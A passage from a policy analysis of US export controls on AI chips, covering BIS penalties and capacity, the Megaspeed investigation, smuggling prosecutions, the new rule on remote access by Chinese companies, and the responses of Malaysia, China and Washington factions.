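| Egregious violation | Up to $100 million | Up to $200 million |

Disclosing a violation can halve the starting penalty, which gives an American supplier a real incentive to report it. BIS then adjusts the penalty for factors such as cooperation and past conduct.

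A rental is harder to value. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a year at $1.60 an hour each pays $14 million, but the chips themselves cost roughly $30 million. If the violation is an in-country transfer of the chips, BIS could argue for using the larger figure, which would raise the maximum penalty from $28 million to $60 million.

Foreign operators can be liable too. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warned colocation data centers, which only host their tenants' servers, that US controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity". But fines can be hard to collect abroad, because courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties.

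| Tool | What it does | Effect on a Malaysian operator with no American assets |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Prison and fines | Small, unless its managers travel to the United States or a country that will extradite them |
| Civil penalty | Up to twice the value of the transaction | Small, if it can do without American goods |
| Denial order | Bars the operator from dealing in items subject to the EAR, and others from supplying it or servicing its equipment | Severe |
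| Entity List | Requires a license for specified items, usually with a presumption of denial | Severe if it needs more chips |
| Letter to its supplier | Requires a license for particular shipments | Severe if it needs more chips |

A denial order is the harshest of these for an operator that doesn't plan to expand, because it also stops American companies and others from servicing the machines the operator already has. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without a trial to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts 180 days, and BIS can renew it. In the remote access rule, BIS threatens foreigners involved in evasion with both "temporary export prohibitions" and the Entity List.

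For an operator that does plan to expand, losing future chips can easily cost more than a fine. An operator with 5,000 H100s might rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Hangzhou while hoping to add another 15,000. At $1.60 an hour per chip, the Hangzhou contract would bring in $14 million a year and the new chips about $210 million. The operator would have to be very confident of keeping the contract secret to risk losing the new chips.

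When the government imposes a license requirement by letter, it can cost a company as much as a penalty, even if the government doesn't accuse the company of anything. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments. That is 15 times the $300 million penalty that Seagate, a hard drive maker, agreed to pay in 2023 for supplying Huawei. BIS described the Seagate penalty as its largest standalone administrative penalty up to then.

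### How a company gets on the Entity List

BIS can list a company without proving a violation. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides, joined by the Treasury where appropriate. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can block a removal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

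Most of BIS's recent cases depend on the Entity List. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that six of the year's first seven export enforcement actions stemmed from Entity List violations. This makes sense because exporters can easily check a public list, and BIS can easily prove that a name was on it. Violations of the remote access rule are much harder to prove. ByteDance wasn't on the list when it rented its chips in Malaysia, so BIS would have to show who the customer's parent was, how much computing power it had, and what the supplier knew about both.

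BIS also added no one to the list between October 2025 and late November 2026. CSIS points out that smuggling networks keep finding new intermediaries, so an unchanged list covers fewer of the relevant companies over time. During that period the administration held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

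New subsidiaries are another gap. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on listed companies to affiliates in which they own at least a 50% stake, then suspended the change in November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed cloud company can set up a new subsidiary that isn't automatically subject to the same restrictions. Suppliers would still have to treat the subsidiary's link to its parent as a red flag, and the five-country license would still apply to chips for Malaysia or Singapore.

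### The size of the agency

Congress gave BIS about $141 million in fiscal 2022, $191 million in each of the next three years, and $235 million in fiscal 2026. Those sums pay for licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. The agency has had roughly 500 to 600 employees in recent years, and about a dozen export control officers abroad. As of 2025, only one officer, based in Singapore, covered Southeast Asia, and he also covered Australia.

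BIS's basic method of inspection is the end-use check, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised. BIS reported more than 1,500 of these checks in fiscal 2023, a record at the time. They covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to machine tools, in dozens of countries.

People have complained for years that BIS lacks money. In 2022 a CSIS report described its technology as being "in a dreadful state" after chronic underfunding, according to Focus Technica's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say*. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the report, thought that about $45 million a year, which he compared to the cost of "a helicopter or two", would pay for the software BIS needed and the staff to use it. The head of BIS at the time agreed that it needed the money. Congress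 has since increased the budget by about twice that amount, but BIS has also had to enforce much broader controls on Russia and several rounds of chip rules.

Tencent's reported $7 billion cloud lease from Oracle would have been worth about 30 times BIS's annual budget.

The remote access rule creates more or less work for BIS depending on which part of it the agency concentrates on. The largest rentals are few and close together. In the records ChinaTalk examined, nearly all the overseas computing power with links to Chinese tenants was in Johor or on Batam. An officer in Singapore can drive to Johor and take the ferry to Batam. A dozen trained people who can read cloud contracts could probably keep track of those sites.

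Licensing is a bigger job. Before the rule, BIS already handled about 40,000 applications a year for all products. The five-country requirement now adds shipments as small as a single server. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies all have the same 90-day deadline, so BIS will get their applications at about the same time. Each application may involve tracing the ownership of hundreds of tenants. No public count of the affected data centers exists, and there could be hundreds or thousands of applications, depending on how suppliers bundle their shipments.

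An overloaded agency can still stop chip shipments, because they can't go ahead without a license. But it stops a Malaysian hospital's order along with one from a front for ByteDance. Finding a data center that never applies for a license takes investigators, and a slow licensing office doesn't help with that.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known investigation so far concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarizes a New York Times investigation of the company. The Times reported that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. The newspaper alleged that Megaspeed made the chips available to Chinese companies or reexported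 them to China. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls.

The Commerce and Justice departments described the official investigation in a joint statement in November 2026:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.
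- In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police also carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who isn't related to her, later testified that the company's general counsel had decided to stop selling, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

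Whether the chip shipments stopped is disputed. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025, from Nvidia or through other companies. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If Nvidia is right, prosecutors would struggle to blame the supplier for those sales, but they could still pursue anyone who lied about where the chips were going.

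Seventeen months after Nvidia's own decision, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, along with six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In the rule, which Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would be involved in diverting advanced chips "to unauthorized end uses or end users", but did not say that any diversion had happened.

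The listing also doesn't specify whether the feared diversion was smuggling or renting. Officials and journalists have mostly talked about smuggling, but the listing's wording is broad enough to cover both. In the remote access rule, BIS also uses "diversion" for chips that end up serving Chinese companies from a foreign data center, as an article by the law firm K&L Gates shows.

One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix in 2024, and Speedmatrix pledged its whole business as collateral, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted advanced chips, and promised to fight the listing. Apex may never have diverted chips, but BIS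 only has to believe there is a significant risk to list a company.

Critics have asked why the listing took so long. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted it for months, and that the Commerce Department controlled the decision. The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee, but the other three would be a majority of its five members if the Treasury took part. If Bessent is right, the problem was probably getting the case to a vote. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Delay can be justified because a public listing may lead suspects to destroy evidence, but the New York Times had already made the investigation public in October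 2025.

How much the listing adds is also debatable. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, noticed that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to keep Nvidia's chips from Megaspeed, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, and seems to be right about advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule for those chips already applies worldwide, so they are subject to the EAR with or without the footnote. The listing changes how BIS reviews license applications, which now face a presumption of denial. McGuire's point holds for less powerful chips from Taiwan that aren't otherwise subject to the EAR.

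As of early December 2026, the government had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, who Megaspeed says left the company in August 2025. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent elsewhere, and Malaysia is looking into whether chips left the country, according to The Korea Times. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has ordered the Commerce Department to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* reports.

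### The smuggling prosecutions

By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling since President Trump returned to office, according to the joint statement. These are the main cases over AI chips:

| Announced | Where | Alleged scheme | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | Two people shipped H100s and other Nvidia processors through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
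| November 2025 | Florida | Four people used a company that posed as a real estate business to send chips through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s, plus H100 and H200 shipments that agents stopped |
| December 2025 | Texas | A network relabeled H100s and H200s in American warehouses | At least $160 million |
| March 2026 | New York | Three people with links to Super Micro sent its servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia | At least $510 million, out of sales of about $2.5 billion |
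| Autumn 2026 | California | One man smuggled Nvidia chips to China | More than $300 million |

The Texas case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, produced a conviction when Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Houston-area company, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan", before the chips left the country, Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. Prosecutors also charged two other men, one of them the head of a Virginia company owned by a Chinese technology firm, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. At around $30,000 each, the $160 million worth of chips in the case would number some 5,300, about seven times what a data center can now rent to Chinese companies without a license.

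On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to some customers in China. Prosecutors may therefore find it harder to persuade a jury that the earlier shipments were a grave threat to national security, although his decision didn't make those shipments legal.

The Super Micro case is the largest and the most informative about inspections. Prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy servers for auditors to find while the real ones were on their way to China. If that's true, inspectors doing an end-use check who counted the machines without switching them on could have concluded that none were missing. The kind of location check in the Chip Security Act would have been much harder to fool.

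The joint statement also claimed that monetary penalties in export cases had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration. That seems unlikely to refer to total penalties, because Seagate alone settled for $300 million under Biden, so the total since then would have to exceed $5.4 billion. One of the biggest settlements of the current administration, with the equipment maker Applied Materials in February 2026, was about $252 million. The departments may have been comparing something narrower, such as the average penalty.

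### How many chips do smugglers get through?

For a long time Nvidia denied that smuggling was much of a problem. In late 2025 Jensen Huang was still saying publicly that he had seen no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told senators under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He had strong reasons to deny it, so his testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

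Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain, as one would expect for an illegal trade. The most widely cited comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Working largely from press reports and other indirect evidence, they estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

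ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of the chips inside China implies a rough ceiling of about 900,000 H100-equivalents for all foreign chips combined, including those that companies imported legally.

The diversions that prosecutors describe with some precision in court cases add up to about $1 billion, or roughly 25,000 chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of a server. That is less than a fifth of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 alone, although the cases cover several years. If all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, the total would be nearer 75,000, or about half the median estimate. If the true figure for 2024 was close to 10,000, prosecutors have been catching most of the trade. The middle of the range seems more likely, given how many chips outsiders have reported seeing in Chinese data centers, and would mean that most smugglers have not been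 caught.

Charges may still deter people who haven't been caught. A B300 rack reportedly costs more than four times as much in China as elsewhere, which suggests that smuggling has become riskier or more difficult. The higher price doesn't show that enforcement is the cause, since strong demand for the newest chips would also push it up.

### No penalty yet for renting alone

The United States doesn't appear to have fined, criminally charged or issued a denial order against any company for remote access alone. That isn't surprising, because BIS had advised for years that providing computing power wasn't subject to the EAR. It now claims that some large rentals have needed a license since 2023, but it hasn't publicly penalized anyone on that basis. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a license, so an absence of cases before then is weak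 evidence of whether the rule will work.

Senators tend to discuss smuggling and remote access together. At the December hearing, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott spoke of "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" in a single sentence (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But the evidence in the smuggling cases mostly concerns moving goods. Agents could open a box, compare a label with a serial number, or show that a customs form gave the wrong destination. Several defendants also lived or did business in the United States, where agents could arrest them and search their warehouses.

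A rental in Johor involves none of that. The contract, invoices and login records may all be in Malaysia, along with everyone who could explain them. A California supplier's records may show only that it sold servers to a Malaysian company. BIS's presumption of knowledge when a data center won't answer questions would help in a civil case against that supplier, but much less in a criminal case, where prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the supplier acted willfully.

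Rentals are harder to hide than smuggling in one way, because a smuggler needs to keep the secret only until the chips reach the buyer. A Chinese developer that rents 36,000 chips needs the operator's cooperation every day for years, pays an invoice every month, and relies on dozens of employees who know who the customer is. The operator's lenders and auditors usually know too. Nscale's dependence on a ByteDance subsidiary, for example, became public through an ordinary company filing. This helps investigators with very large rentals, but much less when a developer rents 800 chips through a reseller.

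Slow enforcement is a bigger problem. BIS opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and put the company on the Entity List in November 2026. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about 17 days. BIS could still punish the operator two years later, but the developer would already have its model, and there would be no chips in China to seize.

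Before the new rule, renting was also the safer choice legally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called it "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't get the chips themselves. A smuggler risked up to 20 years in prison, while an operator that rented the same chips to the same customer apparently risked no penalty. A willful violation of the remote access rule now carries the same maximum sentence as smuggling. Whether operators take that seriously will probably depend on the first few cases. BIS could quickly show that it will enforce the rule by denying supplies to one large data center that misses the February deadline.

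## Will other governments cooperate, and will Washington hold to the rule?

Before BIS can punish a data center for missing the February deadline, it has to find out who is renting the center's chips. Most of that information is abroad, so BIS needs help from governments that had no part in writing the rule. The US government also has to keep supporting the rule while it negotiates with China over trade and licenses sales of some of the same chips.

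### Why American agents need permission abroad

The United States can write rules about American chips in Malaysia, but it can't send agents there to enforce them without Malaysia's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case (1927) that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". A BIS agent who searched a data center in Johor on his own authority would violate Malaysia's sovereignty and probably its criminal law. That is why Commerce Department agents went to Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement, as The Korea Times reports.

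Getting records raises a similar problem. An American court can order Oracle to hand over its contracts for Johor, because Oracle is in the United States. If a Malaysian operator with no American presence refuses, prosecutors have to ask Malaysia for help under a treaty the two countries signed in 2006. Malaysian law generally rules out such help when the conduct wouldn't be a crime in Malaysia. A false customs declaration is a crime there, but renting servers to ByteDance isn't, so the treaty should be more useful in smuggling cases than in rental cases.

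BIS can put pressure on a government that blocks inspections. In October 2022 it announced that if a host government held up an end-use check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the company being checked on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days the company could go on the Entity List. China, which had been blocking checks, soon began to allow them, and that December BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. If the threat worked on China, it would probably work on Malaysia. But inspectors mainly learn where the goods are from these checks, not who has logged in to use them.

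### What Malaysia has done

Malaysia's ministers quickly said that operators should follow the rule. The second finance minister told Bloomberg "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, treats compliance as a condition of buying American chips, and so mainly as the buyer's responsibility. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he also wants the United States to check the buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring chips in.

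Each government is therefore hoping for information from the other. In late November Johari's ministry had no details of the data centers' Chinese customers. It was also waiting for Washington to clarify the rule, so it hadn't sent operators an official notice, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

Malaysia has taken or announced three measures of its own:

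- **Permits.** Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. (The Straits Times gives July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), which carries the same story, has the right year.)
- **Disclosure.** On 12 November 2026 Johari said that a law would make data centers disclose their electricity consumption and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. He later limited this to GPUs under US export controls. The government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027.
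- **Blacklisted companies.** After BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia told its investment agency to notify data centers not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

The permits cover servers that a smuggler takes from Johor to Shenzhen, 200 at a time or otherwise, but not servers in Johor that a developer in Hangzhou uses remotely. The instruction about Megaspeed goes further than American law, because the Entity List restricts what suppliers can send to a company but doesn't stop a Malaysian landlord from renting space to that company.

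Disclosure would give inspectors a rough check on the number of chips. A data center that declares 5,000 H100s should need about 7 megawatts for them, at 1.4 kilowatts each. If it uses 20 megawatts, it may have more chips than it declared. But since the law won't cover GPUs outside US controls, the operator could say that the rest of the power goes to Huawei chips.

Neither figure identifies the tenants. Johari's ministry says it will also collect customer information under the new requirements, which would help BIS much more. But Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out in the same Straits Times story that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He suggests a confidential channel for reporting to the authorities. A statute could override the agreements, but it probably won't be in force by 17 February, when existing data centers must have their licenses.

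### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Singapore helps when someone may have broken its own laws, for instance by lying to customs officers about where Megaspeed's servers were going. But a Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that the country isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that rents chips abroad doesn't appear to break any Singaporean law, so BIS can't count on the same help with rentals.

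Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil don't appear to have announced any measures in response to the rule. This matters most to BIS in Indonesia, where several of the reported Chinese rentals are.

### The pressure on host countries, and the cost of giving in

BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. According to Legal 500, such countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower export control status, and the people involved could face penalties. When BIS reviews license applications for chips going to any of the five countries, it will also consider how well that country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS.

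That last point probably gives BIS its most useful leverage. Officials can apply it shipment by shipment, and operators would soon complain to their own government about delays. Import restrictions would be less precise. Malaysia tests and packages roughly 13 percent of the world's chips, many of them for American companies, which would share the cost.

Malaysia's economy as a whole looks able to absorb the loss of Chinese tenants. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, at RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion). But CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a worst case would lower GDP growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, compared with growth of 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The worst case assumed that data center operations would be disrupted for six months and that companies would postpone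 a quarter of the capacity under construction.

Malaysia would also have more to lose by defying Washington. American companies invested about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China, and recipients with American parent companies don't need the five-country license. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift towards these recipients. The losers will mostly be operators with Chinese tenants. Malaysia's promise to comply is therefore believable, but its government could grant every American request without looking for violations itself.

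### How China could retaliate

On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as translated in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China doesn't appear to have carried out the threat by early December.

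China's strongest legal tool is the Export Control Law of 2020, which allows reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls to harm China. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. It can tighten their export formally or just process licenses slowly, which is harder to prove. It also has a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended it until late November 2026, and it's unclear whether the suspension continues.

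China could also put pressure on data center operators. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets a Chinese company sue anyone who carries out a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against it. If a Malaysian operator cancels ByteDance's lease because of the American rule, ByteDance could in principle sue it in a Chinese court. An operator with no business in China would have little to fear from such a suit, but one with a Chinese parent or Chinese lenders might have to break either the American rule or the Chinese law.

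Beijing has reasons to wait. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told NDTV that Trump is Xi's "best option" and that reimposing rare earth controls would wreck the trade truce.

### What happened when Trump met Xi

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. AI chips didn't come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The US government doesn't appear to have changed or delayed the rule then or since, and BIS listed Megaspeed the following week.

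Washington also signaled that it might not add further limits. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the remote access has been curtailed" and that the US needed no further limits on selling older Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). CNA cites American press reports that Trump has put off tougher chip limits.

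The rule faces a harder test in January 2027, when the trade truce that the two countries reached in October 2025 is now due to expire, on the 10th. The truce included an understanding that the US would hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady flow of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. China can argue that the remote access rule breaks that understanding, and American officials can reply that China has delivered fewer rare earths than they expected.

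### The rule BIS has already traded away

Washington may suspend an export control in negotiations with China, as it did with BIS's affiliates rule. The rule, issued in September 2025, extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned, in total, by listed parties. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths. In the truce that followed, the US suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending those controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

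BIS enforced the rule for about six weeks before suspending it. The suspension was due to last a year, until 9 November 2026, but BIS has extended it to match the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't revised the rule, which will take effect again after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

US officials say they don't bargain over national security controls. In September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his side had taken all such export controls "off the table", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). But that same week, Bessent announced an extension of the truce, which kept the affiliates rule suspended. That rule is hard to describe as anything but a national security control, since it stops companies on a national security blacklist from buying through their subsidiaries.

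BIS could suspend the remote access rule just as easily, because ECRA lets it act without asking for public comment first. The timing might encourage a suspension, because the truce ends 38 days before the deadline for existing data centers, and a deal in January could exempt them before any had to comply. An operator with a profitable Chinese tenant therefore has some reason to delay applying until it sees what the negotiators do.

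### Selling H200s while restricting rentals

Under its January 2026 policy, BIS sets conditions on the H200-class chips it licenses for China. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. For each product, the seller can ship China at most half as much computing power as it ships to American customers. The government collects a 25 percent import tariff when the chips arrive for testing, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

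BIS hasn't published how many H200s it has licensed or how many have arrived in China, and ECRA keeps individual license records confidential. But the sales don't seem to have transformed the Chinese market. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times. The newspaper also describes opposition to Nvidia's return in both the United States and China.

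American policy treats a Chinese developer's options quite differently:

| What the developer wants | How BIS reviews it | Can the US stop the use later? |
|---|---|---|
| To buy 1,000 H200s for Shenzhen | Case by case, with a 25 percent charge | No |
| To rent 1,000 H200s in Johor | Case by case | Yes, by pressing the operator |
| To buy 1,000 B200s for Shenzhen | Presumption of denial | No |
| To rent 1,000 B200s in Johor | Case by case | Yes, by pressing the operator |

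Jensen Huang argues that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on American technology and discourages it from developing its own. Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick largely accept this, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). On that view, it makes sense to restrict rentals of Blackwell chips. Otherwise, Chinese companies could use the best chips in Malaysia, and limiting sales in China to second-best chips would achieve much less.

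The argument is weaker for renting H200s. If a Chinese developer is going to use an H200 anyway, the US should prefer that the chip be in Johor, where an operator can close the account and the developer can't hand the machine to the army. Selling the chip gives up that control permanently. The dependence argument is also hard to test. China's suppliers are gaining share while American sales are restricted. This could mean that the restrictions are driving buyers to Huawei, or that China would replace American chips whatever Washington did.

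The sales also weaken the American case abroad. A Malaysian minister can reasonably ask why his country's data centers should turn away Chinese customers that Nvidia can supply directly. Trump has suggested that the US might also sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

### Who in Washington wants the rule?

In its press release, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation, particularly since ECRA assigns this work to the Commerce Department.

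Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* cites CNN's sources as saying that Commerce had resisted the restrictions while Bessent, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushed for them. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent pressed for months and got his way only hours before Trump left for Asia. By then Huang had resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, and the scandal had made chip controls front-page news. Nvidia has since reinstated him. The administration may be less interested in enforcing the rule once the publicity fades.

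Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six people briefed on or present at the discussions, report that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips in May, August and November. Each time, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, reportedly stalled. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about the delays. Most of these accounts come from unnamed officials, who may have wanted to make Lutnick look bad, but BIS's press release lends them some support. Hindustan Times reports that Trump said one of the two secretaries wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blow-up".

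The split matters because Lutnick's Commerce Department has to carry out the rule. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications alongside Commerce, but the Treasury normally doesn't, so the Treasury secretary, the rule's strongest supporter in the cabinet, won't usually see them. Commerce could weaken the rule by approving most applications, and outsiders might not find out for months.

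### What companies and Congress want

Nvidia used to defend overseas clouds that served Chinese companies. Since the rule came out, it has emphasized its new tracking software while continuing to argue for sales to China. The large American cloud companies don't appear to have taken a public position. The rule helps them by making it harder for their Malaysian competitors to get chips, but it also threatens contracts such as Oracle's with ByteDance. They may say more in their comments on the rule.

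Members of both parties in Congress mostly want tougher controls. The House easily passed the Remote Access Security Act. Its sponsor, Republican Michael Lawler, says cloud computing gives China "a real tool to sidestep" existing restrictions, according to The Korea Times. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has accused Lutnick of undermining national security by failing to act. Another bill would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA this would probably be "a pretty big red line" for China.

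Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, a week before the truce expires. If Congress puts limits on remote access into the defense bill, Trump can't suspend them in a trade deal the way BIS suspended the affiliates rule, unless the bill lets him waive them. The Commerce Department would still decide how hard to look for violations.
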